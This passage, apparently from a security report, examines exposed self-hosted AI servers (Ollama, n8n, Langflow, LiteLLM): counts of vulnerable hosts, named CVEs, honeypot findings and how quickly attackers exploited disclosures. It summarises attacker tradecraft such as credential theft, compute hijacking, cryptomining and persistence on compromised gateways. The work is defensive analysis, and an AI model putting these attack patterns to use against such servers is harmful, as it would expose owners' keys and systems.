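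A missing CVE matters because many organisations decide what to update using software that looks up flaws in public databases. One such program, Renovate, checks which components a project uses and proposes newer versions. On 8 May, four days after the CVE record appeared, Renovate filed *fix(deps)* (2026), a request to move one project from Ollama 0.3.6 to 0.17.1, and labelled it as a security update. By then, the fixed release had been available for ten weeks.

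Ollama publishes new releases often, and some owners got the memory fix by accident when they updated to run new models. Release 0.17.4, for example, advertised Qwen 3.5, and anyone who installed it for that model also got the fix. Owners who had set up a server and left it alone had no such reason to update. The request to replace version 0.12.11 in the military repository was made after 0.24.0 had been released. This shows how far behind even a managed software collection can be, though it doesn't mean that an exposed server was running the old version.

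Automatic updates helped less than they should have. According to the release notes for 0.17.4, users on 0.17.1 would have to download the new version manually. They already had the memory fix but could miss later ones. On Windows, the update program had flaws that were still unpatched on 10 May, and *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) advised owners to turn off automatic updates. Owners who did so had to rely on security notices, which Ollama had not provided for Bleeding Llama.

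#### The claim of 300,000 servers

Cyera said that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed and that the flaw was "immediately and broadly exploitable". It gave no source or method for the number. Snapshots from the same year show between 12,000 and 25,000 servers, and even the SentinelLABS total for 293 days is far below 300,000. The closest published figure is the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues found across 15 products. Cyera may have mistaken that total for a count of Ollama alone, but this is a guess.

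The figure would be misleading even if it were correct, because it counts all exposed servers, including those running release 0.17.1 or later, which were not vulnerable to this flaw. No published scan shows how many exposed servers were running earlier versions in May.

Roughly between several hundred and 25,000 servers were vulnerable to Bleeding Llama on the day of its disclosure. The upper limit is the whole exposed population, including decoys. The lower limit is based on LeakIX's finding in February that about 1,000 of its 12,269 servers, or 8%, were open to CVE-2024-37032. This older flaw, which the cloud security company Wiz disclosed in 2024, lets a malicious model source write files on the server and then take full control of it. Every release with that flaw is also vulnerable to Bleeding Llama, so the lower limit holds unless many of these owners updated during the spring.

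The owners of the 1,000 servers had missed a widely publicised fix for well over a year, so better release notes would probably not have reached them. LeakIX adds that most people install Ollama through Docker, where it runs with full administrator rights inside its container. An intruder who uses the older flaw gets those rights and can sometimes take control of the whole machine.

### Who connects to an open server

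Researchers use decoys to see who looks for Ollama servers. GreyNoise, a company that sells data on internet attacks, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions, or 88%, in 11 days (GreyNoise, 2026).

GreyNoise thinks the operator of the two addresses was looking for badly configured servers that pass strangers' requests on to a paid account, which would be more valuable than Ollama servers. The operator tried over 70 model names, including commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and sent harmless test questions, such as how many states the United States has. Because the same addresses had previously been used in attempts to exploit over 200 other flaws, GreyNoise attributes the search to a professional attacker who was compiling a list of targets.

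GreyNoise describes a smaller campaign in the same data that tried to make servers connect to outside addresses. It involved 62 IP addresses in 27 countries and peaked over Christmas. GreyNoise believes security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind it. One operator and some possible researchers account for most of the 91,403 total, so it is a poor measure of how many attackers there are.

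#### The Danish decoys

Elzer and colleagues built a decoy called Ollure and ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were at the cloud company DigitalOcean in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. At each site, one copy gave fixed answers, while the other remembered earlier requests and could do simple sums. The four copies received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

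| What the visitor wanted | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| See the models or the version | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Run a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download a model to the server | 3,832 | 1.3% |
| Create, upload or delete a model | 151 | 0.05% |

Request totals are again a poor guide to the number of visitors. The busiest address sent 63,690 requests to a single type of decoy, over a fifth of the total, while the median address sent two or three. About 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. Some visitors were research scanners such as Censys and Shodan, so the nearly 80% of requests that only gathered information were a mix of harmless surveys and preparation for attacks.

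*InferD* describes a similar pattern for decoys of several AI products, including Ollama. Over eight weeks between May and July 2026, Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. The first request arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the server. 71% of the addresses sent only one request.

The openly hostile requests in the Danish data are few but varied. In 55 download requests, visitors gave a file path instead of a model name, in some cases the location of cloud passwords or private keys. With another 10, they tried to make the server contact addresses on its internal network. In 29 cases, someone tried to create a model under the name of a well-known one, which could trick the owner into using a doctored copy. In another 27 requests, visitors tried to insert a message asking for a Bitcoin donation. Visitors also tried to install software that mines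 cryptocurrency, but Elzer and colleagues give no count.

Elzer and colleagues saw attempts to use two known flaws, a file-path flaw from 2024 and a 2026 flaw that makes the server send requests on an attacker's behalf. They report no attempts to use Bleeding Llama, although their decoys went online eight weeks after it was disclosed. This is only weak evidence that attackers were ignoring it, because the attack begins with a file upload and they do not list uploads among the decoys' functions.

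#### Theft of computing power

The most obvious reason to take over a model server is to use it for free. The owner pays for the electricity or the rented machine, and the intruder can produce spam or phishing messages without a commercial provider's monitoring. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* sampled 254 servers in the EU and found 30 with model formats that the author associates with Nvidia's expensive data-centre chips. At any time, between 8% and 12% of the sample had a model loaded in memory, so most had capacity to spare.

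The Danish decoys recorded very little real work. Of the 56,063 requests to run a model, over 31,000 asked for sums, and many others asked the model to repeat a word or reverse a string of letters. Only 51 asked for computer code and 19 for harmful content. Small tasks like these are a sensible way to check that a server has a working model before using it. Decoys with fixed answers would fail many of the checks, and a thief would move on. The study is therefore better evidence of how thieves might select servers than of how much computing power they steal from real ones.

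Visitors also tried 501 times to download models altered to remove their refusals. In over 9,600 requests, they tried to run a model that Ollama accesses through a cloud service, where heavy use could run up costs for the server's owner. In 172 requests, they told the model to say it was a more capable one, either Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. Someone selling access to stolen servers would have a reason to do this, although Elzer and colleagues do not conclude that the visitors were selling access.

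Some evidence also comes from outside the decoys. SC Media reports that Pillar Security found a campaign against exposed AI servers, which it called Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The scale of such theft is hard to establish because many victims have no record of it. According to LeakIX, Ollama does not log requests by default, so an owner may notice only slower answers or a higher bill.

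## n8n: three in four servers on a critically flawed release

n8n is a workflow platform on which people automate office tasks by linking steps on a screen, often without writing code. A workflow starts with a trigger, such as a new email or a completed web form, and passes the result from one step to the next. A support team might have n8n take each new complaint, ask an AI model how urgent it is, look up the customer in a database and post a summary in the team's chat. The company behind n8n offers it as a cloud service, but anyone can also install it on their own server.

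### Why owners put it online

Many people expose Ollama by accident, but n8n often needs a public address to do its job. GitHub, Stripe (payments) and Zendesk (customer support) can all notify n8n when something happens, such as a payment. These notifications, called webhooks, arrive only if the sender can reach n8n over the internet. The forms and chat windows that n8n provides for customers also have to be public. The article *n8n*, on the German technology news site heise online, advises keeping the software off the internet, which would stop all of these workflows. Owners can instead publish only the webhook and form addresses and keep the editor, where people build workflows, on a private network. This requires a proxy in front of n8n and some knowledge of how to set it up.

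Public webhooks are another risk. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/N8n package* lists flaws in n8n's Stripe, GitHub and Zendesk triggers. All three accepted messages without checking the sender's digital signature, so anyone who knew the address of a Stripe workflow could report a payment that never happened. A shop that used that workflow to ship orders would then have sent out goods for free.

### The credentials inside

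n8n stores passwords and keys for the services it connects. Cybersecurity Dive names Salesforce, which holds customer records, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI among the accounts at risk. Workflows run at night with nobody there to type a password, so n8n has to be able to read the stored credentials itself. Encrypting them therefore does little against an intruder who controls the running program.

Because of one flaw on GitLab's list, n8n put a Google account's private key in a part of each login token that was encoded but not encrypted. Any system that logged the token also recorded the key. Owners who used these tokens need to replace the key as well as update n8n.

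Attackers can also steal credentials without using a flaw in n8n. In January 2026, they published malicious add-ons posing as legitimate integrations, and Hinton reports that at least eight collected credentials while workflows ran. Updating n8n would not have prevented this, because the owners had installed the malicious code themselves.

### The version study

Censys found n8n on 113,926 hosts in July 2026, about 10% more than the 103,476 reported seven months earlier in its *December 22 Advisory* (2025), though a later change in Censys' counting rules may hide some growth. n8n therefore probably contributed little to the 63% rise in the overall AI total.

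Censys could read the version on 89% of the July hosts. It compared those versions with the ranges affected by n8n flaws that scored 9.0 or higher and became public between December 2025 and May 2026. According to Pogorelec, 76.1% fell within at least one range. A Censys chart gives the number of hosts as 76,991.

"Three in four" is a fair summary of the share of exposed n8n servers on an affected release, even if owners who hide their version are much more or less careful than the rest. The 76,991 hosts known to run an affected release are 76.1% of those with a readable version, which puts the number with a readable version at about 101,200, or 88.8% of the total. Across all exposed servers, the share would be 68% if no server with a hidden version ran an affected release and 79% if all of them did.

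Some of the flaws work only with particular settings. Excluding these flaws lowers the share to 75.9%, or about 200 fewer servers. The drop is small because several flaws usually affect the same old release, so most servers exposed to an excluded flaw are still exposed to another.

The median server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind the latest version, so half of the servers ran a release from about March 2026 or later. Only 24% of servers ran a release outside every affected range, so at least 26% ran one of these newer releases and still lacked a critical fix. The owners of these roughly 26,000 servers had installed or updated n8n since about March. The headline figure also includes servers that nobody has updated for a year.

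Censys also found that 67% of exposed n8n servers had no protective proxy in front. The share among all public n8n servers is probably lower, because a scan of addresses can miss servers behind a shared front end. Even with a proxy, an attack will get through just as easily if the proxy forwards every request without requiring a password or restricting access to the editor.

### What the version leaves open

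The study does not show how many of the 76,991 servers a stranger could break into. Sabin (2026) gives the same caveat in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*. A login, the choice of workflows or a fix for an older version can block an attack.

#### Logins

Attackers can use several of the critical flaws only if they have an account on the server. OSV's *GHSA-gfvg-qv54-r4pc* (2026) describes one, with a severity score of 9.4, that lets users who can edit workflows read sensitive files from the machine. Reports on the Censys study say it excluded flaws that need special settings but do not mention excluding those that need a login, so the 75.9% figure should not be read as the share of servers that someone without an account could attack.

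CVE-2025-68613 lets a logged-in user run commands on the server. Attackers have exploited the flaw, and CISA has added it to its KEV catalog. Intel 471, a company that monitors cybercrime, does not consider the login requirement a substantial barrier. Attackers can guess passwords, reuse stolen ones or register an account on servers that allow it.

Whether that flaw counts as critical depends on which score is used. GitHub rated it 9.9, but heise online gives 8.8, which would put it below the threshold. The choice probably has little effect on Censys's total, since most servers old enough to have this flaw would also have a later critical one.

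#### Settings and older versions

Other critical flaws need no login but affect only certain workflows. CVE-2026-27493 (score 9.5) lets a stranger submit text that n8n treats as an instruction. According to GitLab's description, it affects only forms that insert a visitor's answer into a later field. A server without such a form is safe from this flaw even on an old release, but a version scan does not show whether a server has one.

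n8n also repairs older versions alongside the newest. At the end of February 2026, it released fixes as 2.10.1, 2.9.3 and 1.123.22. A careless scan would treat everything below 2.10.1 as vulnerable and wrongly include servers on the other two. Censys could avoid this error because each repaired release has its own number, and Pogorelec describes the study as using affected ranges. Back-ported fixes therefore probably cause few errors in this count.

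### The January flaw

The security company Cyera discovered the most serious n8n flaw of the winter, CVE-2026-21858, which became known as Ni8mare. OSV's *GHSA-v4pr-fm98-w9pg* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0 and lists every release from 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0 as affected. n8n did not properly check what kind of data a form submission contained, so someone without an account could use some forms to read files on the server.

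Those files may contain secrets that help an intruder gain further access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* warns that attackers could combine Ni8mare with CVE-2026-21877, which lets a privileged user run code. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* describes a similar combination with CVE-2025-68613. These combinations are why some accounts say Ni8mare lets strangers run commands, whereas the official advisory describes access to files.

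#### Fifty days of silence

n8n released the fix on 18 November 2025 and announced the flaw on 7 January 2026, 50 days later. Ollama's owners waited even longer to learn about Bleeding Llama, partly because of trouble getting a CVE number. n8n waited on purpose. In n8n's *Security Advisory*, the company explains that it wanted customers to have time to update and feared widespread attacks if it spoke too early.

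The delay helped owners who update regularly, because they had the fix before most attackers knew about the flaw. Owners who update only when they hear about a danger went seven weeks without knowing they needed the fix. During that time they relied on attackers not studying the code changes, which n8n publishes with each release. Cybersecurity Dive reported no evidence of exploitation in the days after the announcement.

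#### How many servers were open to attack?

CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n* repeats Cyera's estimate that the flaw affected about 100,000 servers. Two weeks earlier, Censys had counted 103,476 exposed n8n hosts across all versions. By that count, Cyera's estimate could be right only if almost every exposed server ran an affected release.

King (2026), in *The Ni8mare Test*, argues that the danger was much smaller. King works at Horizon3.ai, which tests companies' defences, and reports that none of its customers could be attacked through the flaw, even those on affected releases. An attacker needs both a public form and a way to see the file that n8n has read. A chatbot on the same server could provide the second, but King found the chatbot component on only 76 of roughly 70,000 n8n servers listed by a search engine.

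More than 76 servers could be at risk, because King mentions other ways in which a file might leak, and a search engine may miss a chatbot on an inner page. Horizon3.ai sells security testing and benefits when people distrust simple version counts. But n8n's own advisory supports the main point, because it limits the danger to particular form workflows. n8n first said that only form workflows with a file upload field were vulnerable, then withdrew that condition, so more workflows were vulnerable than it had thought.

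Attackers have searched for these servers. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) records 83,334 attempts to exploit the flaw in one week of February. All came from one block of 256 neighbouring addresses, which suggests a single operator. The attempts do not show that any server was breached.

### How quickly owners patched

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners, tracked vulnerable n8n instances after the flaw's disclosure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it found that more than 105,000 of over 230,000 instances were vulnerable on 9 January, and about 59,500 soon afterwards. heise online reports 24,607 vulnerable instances at the beginning of February, including 7,878 in Europe.

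In January, Censys reported only 26,512 hosts on affected releases. The table also includes two later counts of hosts affected by other n8n flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Counter | Servers on an affected release | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Shadowserver | Over 105,000 | CVE-2026-21858 |
| Soon afterwards | Shadowserver | About 59,500 | CVE-2026-21858 |
| January | Censys | 26,512 | CVE-2026-21858 |
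| Early February | Shadowserver | 24,607 | CVE-2026-21858 |
| After late February | Pillar Security | Over 50,000 | CVE-2026-27493 |
| July | Censys | 76,991 | Any critical flaw from December to May |

Shadowserver's count fell by 43% almost at once and by 77% in about four weeks. Owners probably did not patch quite that fast. Some may have taken their servers offline or hidden them behind a proxy, which removes them from the count without fixing the flaw. Shadowserver may also have corrected its first results, as Censys did with its count of industrial systems.

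n8n's cloud service could explain part of the early drop. The advisory states in one place that the company had already upgraded its cloud customers and in another that it would do so within 12 hours. If some upgrades were still under way and Shadowserver's count included cloud servers, tens of thousands could have disappeared from it without any action by their owners.

The gap between Shadowserver and Censys is harder to explain. Shadowserver's total of 230,000 was more than twice Censys's December count, so it may have included cloud servers or counted some installations under several names. Censys may also have been unable to read the version on many hosts in January. According to *CRITICAL* (2021), Shadowserver's reports on vulnerable web services cover any host that "may have a vulnerability", so Shadowserver's figures are no closer to a count of exploitable servers.

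Both counts suggest that servers were more up to date in January than in July. On 9 January, under half of the servers Shadowserver counted lacked a fix that was seven weeks old, and the share was about a quarter in Censys's figures. By July, the median server was four months behind. Many owners may have updated once because of the January publicity and then stopped. Others may have set up n8n in the spring and not updated it since. The comparison is rough because servers with unreadable versions could make the January shares too low.

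The later counts rose because new flaws kept appearing. Pillar Security, which analysed CVE-2026-27493, found over 50,000 potentially vulnerable endpoints, about twice the number that still had the January flaw in early February.

### Eighty flaws in nine months

Researchers and n8n disclosed more than 80 n8n flaws in about nine months, or about two a week, according to Hinton. GitLab's list has some 115 entries for 2026 alone. The numbers are high partly because n8n invites reports through a disclosure programme, so more people look for flaws. A product that nobody examines would have a shorter list and could easily be less safe.

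Most of the entries are flaws that an attacker needs an account to exploit. Many let one employee use another's credentials or read data from a project they should not see. These flaws matter to a company where 200 people share a server, but hardly matter to someone who runs n8n alone. A server's owner still has to read each advisory to find out whether the flaw matters to them.

Some fixes were also incomplete. n8n has a step that works with Git, a tool for storing code, and limits which folders the step may read. After n8n repaired this limit for copying and sending code, three other operations (fetch, pull and push-tags) could still get around it. n8n repaired those too, but owners needed a third update after a third advisory described another way around the limit through a configuration value.

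Each update can disrupt workflows that a business depends on. n8n announced version 2.0, scheduled for 15 December 2025, with a guide to the changes that could break existing workflows and a tool to find them. It now has migration guides for versions 1, 2 and 3. Even a small update can cause trouble. One user who replied to the January advisory suspected that the new release had made AI agent steps time out.

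Fear of version 2.0 is a poor excuse for missing the Ni8mare fix, because owners could install the fix without leaving version 1. It came out in release 1.121.0, almost a month before 2.0. That release also introduced the tool that checks workflows for problems, so owners needed it to prepare for the move to 2.0.

### Does release pace explain the lag?

n8n publishes so often that the number of releases a server is behind is a poor measure of neglect, and 103 releases amount to about four months. n8n's *Release notes 2.x* says that a new minor version, with new features, comes out most weeks. Releasebot's *n8n Release Notes* dates 2.47.0 to 3 November 2026 and 2.48.0 to 10 November. At that rate, four months contain about 17 minor versions. The other 86 or so releases are mostly corrections, around five for each minor version.

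Many of these fixes appear in more than one release. On 1 June, n8n released updates to two minor versions at once. NewReleases, a website that tracks software updates, lists six changes in *github n8n-io/n8n n8n@2.22.6* (2026) and five in *github n8n-io/n8n n8n@2.23.2* (2026). All five are also in 2.22.6. No owner needs to install both, but a count of releases may include both.

n8n also kept updating version 1 after replacing it. Version 1 went from 1.123.11 in early January (NewReleases, *github n8n-io/n8n n8n@2.3.0*, 2026) to 1.123.92 by early November (NewReleases, *github n8n-io/n8n beta*, 2026), or 81 releases in ten months. A server running the newest version 1 release could be fully patched and still appear hundreds of releases behind, depending on how Censys counted.

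The pace of releases thus explains the figure of 103, but a four-month delay is still a risk. If flaws came to light at a steady rate, about 35 became public in that time. The 76.1% figure does not depend on the number of releases, because it includes only servers that lack a fix for a critical flaw. The last of these critical flaws became public in May, so owners had at least a month to respond before the July scan.

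The pace of releases may still cause some of the delay. An owner who tests every workflow before updating cannot update several times a week, and one who updates monthly will sometimes install an urgent fix weeks late. Owners could skip most releases and install only those with security fixes, but this works only if n8n announces the fixes promptly, and it waited 50 days to announce the one for Ni8mare.

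n8n's cloud service shows that servers can be kept up to date when updating them is someone's job. Cloud customers use the same software as people who host their own, and the company upgraded all affected cloud servers itself because of Ni8mare. An employee wrote in the discussion below the advisory that cloud customers usually have to start updates themselves. People who host their own n8n always have to, including on servers they have forgotten.

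## Langflow: attacks within hours of disclosure

Langflow is a free program for building AI agents and workflows by connecting boxes on a screen with lines, where each box is a step. For example, a company could link a chat window to a model and a folder of product manuals so that customers can ask questions about its products. IBM acquired DataStax, the company behind Langflow, and now handles reports of security flaws in the program.

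Far fewer people expose Langflow to the internet than n8n, but attackers have exploited many more of its flaws than that would suggest. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists 12 flaws that attackers had exploited by August 2026, 11 of them for the first time in 2026. All three work at VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws.

### Running code is the purpose

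Each box contains Python code that users can edit and that Langflow runs on the server. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature". An intruder who gets past the login can therefore run commands on the server, whereas with most products they would still have to find a way to do so.

Langflow is designed without a sandbox, a closed-off area in which code can't reach the rest of the machine. A sandbox would make it harder for an intruder to take over the server. It would do less to protect stored keys, because a workflow that searches a database needs the database password even when it runs in a sandbox.

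The login is therefore the main barrier, and for years Langflow did not require it by default. A setting called automatic login signs in every visitor as a superuser, with full control. A comment in the code warns against using the setting outside development, but it stayed on by default until release 1.13.0 in October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

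Sunkavally believed in 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet required a login. Four older flaws seemed to work only without a login or with stolen credentials, so the article calls them questionable. VulnCheck has since added one of the four, CVE-2024-37014, to its list of exploited flaws.

Even when Langflow requires a login, owners can share a workflow with people who have no account. These visitors are supposed to run the workflow as its owner built it. CVE-2026-33017 let them submit a changed version, which could include new code, and Langflow would run it.

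An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-3248, was in a feature that checks users' code for errors. The feature required no login, and parts of the code could run during the check. The fix added a login requirement, but anyone with an account can still run code through the feature, as they can elsewhere in Langflow.

### A few thousand servers

Censys reported that the number of Langflow servers grew 169% in nine months but didn't give the number itself. Other articles cite counts from Censys searches. Sunkavally reports more than 500 exposed servers in April 2025, and VPNCentral's *Langflow Vulnerability Exploited to Execute Malicious Code on Exposed AI Servers* reports roughly 7,000 in June 2026. If the number was about the same in July, 169% growth implies about 2,600 servers in October 2025, and Langflow would make up between 2% and 3% of the AI-related addresses in Censys's July count.

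*Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes about 7,000 servers as "under attack", but that appears to be the number exposed to the internet. Reiter and colleagues found only "hundreds" of vulnerable hosts.

The number of vulnerable servers probably jumped at the end of October. On 28 October, IBM announced two critical flaws that an attacker can exploit without an account. They affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and the only fix was release 1.13.0, which had come out six days earlier. Any server not updated in the previous week was therefore almost certainly running a vulnerable version. IBM did not say whether the flaws affect servers with automatic login turned off, so some of these servers may have been safe.

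Some owners who had just updated Langflow still lacked the fix, because version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 and still had both flaws. n8n, by contrast, has patched several older versions alongside the newest.

IBM's bulletin covered four flaws in all, and the company published records for 29 others on 29 October. These 33 are almost twice the 18 that Censys had counted for the period from 2024 to July 2026. A batch this large probably came from a systematic search. The KEV catalog listed four Langflow flaws in Censys's July count and has listed six since August.

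### Twenty hours in March

Langflow's advisory for CVE-2026-33017 appeared on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. The security company Sysdig recorded the first attack on its decoy servers at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later, and describes the attacks in *CVE-2026-33017* (2026).

Sysdig found no public exploit at the time of the first attack. Attackers didn't need one, because the advisory named the vulnerable part of Langflow and explained how to insert code.

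The first attacks only checked whether the flaw worked. Four internet addresses sent the same test within 35 minutes, and Sysdig thinks a single operator probably controlled them. The operator seems to have used Nuclei, a popular scanning tool, with a privately written test for the new flaw. Other attackers soon followed with their own scripts, looking through files and trying to install more software. Nearly 25 hours after the advisory, one of them began copying the server's environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys.

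Six addresses attacked the decoys within 48 hours. Two of them sent stolen data to the same machine, so as few as two operators may have been behind all six.

The first attack may have come sooner than 20 hours after the advisory, because Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory and could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere. Most owners of real servers probably had longer than 20 hours, because only six addresses reached Sysdig's fleet of decoys in two days. An owner who acted on the second day had a good chance of being in time, but no guarantee.

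Sysdig sells software that detects break-ins in progress, so it benefits when people believe patching is too slow. But its report gives exact times and the attackers' addresses, which other companies can compare with their own records.

### Other flaws took longer

Attackers were much slower to exploit some other Langflow flaws. The table gives dates for five. "By" marks the day VulnCheck added a flaw to its list of exploited flaws, so the first attack may have come earlier.

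| Flaw | Made public | First attack on record | Added to CISA's KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | By 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 5 December 2025 | By 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 20 March 2026 | By 11 August 2026 | Not listed by the end of October |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 27 March 2026 | 20 May 2026 | Not listed by the end of October |

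Horizon3.ai discovered CVE-2025-3248 and reported it on 22 February 2025. It tried GitHub twice, then a bug-reporting service, then email before DataStax replied. Developers added the fix to the public code on 5 March but did not release it until 31 March. For those 26 days, attackers could study the fix, but most owners had no fixed release to install. A third party published an exploit on 9 April, nine days after the release.

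CVE-2026-5027 became public before there was a fix. According to Orca Security, the security company Tenable contacted Langflow three times in January and February 2026, then disclosed the flaw on 27 March. Release 1.9.0 fixed it 18 days later, on 14 April, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). That was about three months after Tenable first contacted Langflow, although The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* says the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix the flaw.

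The recorded date of the first attack also depends on when somebody looks. VulnCheck added CVE-2026-5027 to its list of exploited flaws on 8 June, the day its staff investigated a decoy that an attacker had entered on 20 May. CrowdSec recorded its first attack on CVE-2026-33497 on 19 August, five months after the advisory, but it had only been able to detect this attack since 3 August. VulnCheck had already listed the flaw as exploited on 11 August, so five months is an upper limit on the time between the advisory and the first attack.

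The difficulty of an attack probably explains much of the variation. In June 2026, Sysdig's Clark watched one operator send two requests using CVE-2026-55255 and about five waves of attacks using CVE-2026-33017 to the same server. CVE-2026-55255 has the higher CVSS score, 9.9 against 9.3, because it can expose other customers' workflows on a shared service. But an attacker needs an account and the long random identifier of someone else's workflow to use it. An attacker using CVE-2026-33017 needs neither and gains control of the program, so CVE-2026-55255 adds almost nothing on a server with one user.

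### What attackers did inside

Reiter and colleagues describe two longer break-ins on VulnCheck's decoys, which were real Langflow servers with known flaws. In the first, an attacker entered on 20 May 2026, eight days after the decoy went online. Over the next ten days, the attacker installed remote-access software, set up a task to maintain access to the machine and then ran a program that collects credentials. The program gathered what it found and sent it out in about 20 seconds.

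The second break-in began on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, more than a year after the fix. Cryptocurrency mining software started running on the decoy on 29 May. On 10 June, someone turned off the system's activity log, and by 25 June the decoy was being used to reach other machines. Reiter and colleagues attribute all of this to one attacker, but several people may have been involved, since anyone could enter the decoy.

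Attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, began on 30 August and also targeted credentials. The attackers looked for OpenAI and Amazon keys and for the secret that Langflow uses to sign login tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026). Updating Langflow does not change that secret, so someone who has it can still create a valid login for any account, including an administrator's.

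VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attacks that used three Langflow flaws against its decoys. The count does not measure how many companies lost data, because attackers can break into the same decoy many times.

### Are attackers getting faster?

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* suggests that attacks are coming sooner after disclosure. The median time from a flaw's publication to its KEV listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025, and the number of exploited flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or higher rose from 71 to 146. Each year's figures include only flaws published that year. Rapid7 sells security monitoring and benefits when customers feel short of time.

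The five-day median covers only flaws that CISA added to its catalog, so it does not show how soon attackers will exploit a typical serious flaw, if they do at all. About 18,100 flaws with a score of 7 or higher became public in 2025, and Rapid7 counts only 0.8% of them as exploited that year.

A KEV listing can also come long after the first attack. For the six Langflow flaws in the catalog, CISA's listing came a median of 17 days after VulnCheck's. The longest gap was 157 days, for CVE-2026-0770, which VulnCheck listed on 14 February 2026 and CISA on 21 July. Three days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned of attacks. If CISA began listing flaws sooner, Rapid7's median would fall even if attackers were no faster.

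The other six flaws on VulnCheck's list were not in CISA's catalog. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that its list is more complete, but CrowdSec independently recorded attempts to exploit one of the six.

Some flaws are added to the KEV catalog quickly because attackers were already exploiting them before disclosure. CISA can list such a flaw as soon as it becomes public, so the delay between disclosure and listing is close to zero even though the attackers learned nothing from the announcement.

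#### The missing slow cases

The delay between a flaw's publication and its listing in CISA's KEV catalog can look shorter for recent years because slow cases haven't been listed yet. Two Langflow flaws published in 2025 are now in the catalog. CISA listed CVE-2025-3248 after 28 days. It listed the other in May 2026, after 167 days, according to the dates in Gridinsoft's *Langflow CVE-2025-34291*. At the end of 2025, the median delay for Langflow flaws published that year was 28 days, based on one case. With both cases, it is 97.5 days.

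The same problem could affect Rapid7's comparison if its 2024 figures include flaws that CISA added to its catalog in 2025, because those flaws had a year longer to be added than the 2025 ones. The mean delay, which fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days, would be especially sensitive because a few very slow cases can raise it a lot.

Sysdig cites figures from a project called Zero Day Clock that show an even steeper fall, with the median time to exploit dropping from 771 days for 2018 to hours for 2024. A flaw published in mid-2024 had been public for only about 630 days when Sysdig wrote, so a 771-day delay could not yet have appeared in the data. These missing slow cases are unlikely to explain the whole fall, so attackers probably have become faster, though by less than the figures suggest.

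The rise from 71 to 146 exploited flaws also partly reflects better detection. Only about 12% more flaws became public in 2025 than in 2024, which explains little of the increase. Better monitoring may explain more. VulnCheck set up its Langflow decoys in 2026, the same year that 11 of the 12 exploited Langflow flaws entered its list.

### Why a small product still matters

Compromising a few thousand servers can cause harm well beyond those machines, because Langflow, like n8n, stores keys to other services. Attackers also don't need many targets to make an exploit worthwhile. Someone wrote one for CVE-2026-33017 in less than a day, and a scanner can then test thousands of servers automatically.

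Later attackers may not have to write their own exploit code. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reports that Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing and carrying out attacks, gained six Langflow modules in October. Five of them target critical flaws that allow remote code execution.

n8n has about 16 times as many exposed servers as Langflow, so a similar flaw there would be worth more to an attacker. But the number of servers alone does not determine how soon attacks begin. Attackers were not known to have used n8n's Ni8mare flaw in the days after its announcement, probably because it works only on servers with certain forms and many owners already had the fix.

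Langflow's March flaw was far easier to exploit because it needed only one request and no login. If a larger product has a flaw like that and the advisory explains how it works, its owners should expect attacks within a day. They will probably have more time if an attacker first needs an account or an unusual setting. Tenable's severity rating for CVE-2026-5027 assumes that an attacker needs a basic account, but VPNCentral notes that automatic login can make this requirement much easier to meet.

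## LiteLLM: one server that holds every key

LiteLLM is a free gateway between a company's software and AI models from many providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a gateway, each application needs its own provider key, a password that gives software access to a paid account. LiteLLM lets the company store its provider keys in one place and give each team a virtual key, which works only at the gateway and can have a spending limit. If a virtual key leaks, an administrator can cancel it without changing anything at the providers.

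Keeping every key in one gateway is safer than copying one OpenAI key into 30 applications, as long as nobody breaks into the gateway. LiteLLM is also a library that developers build into their own programs, often without running a gateway. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports finding LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments.

### What an intruder gains

Microsoft (2026) describes a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway. The intruder first read the running program's settings. These can include provider keys, the database password and the master key, which gives full control of the gateway. The intruder then installed software that mines cryptocurrency and removed rivals' mining software. After that, the intruder copied model settings and virtual keys from the gateway's database, and finally added their own login key to the machine. Removing only the mining software would have left the intruder with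 the stolen keys and a way back in.

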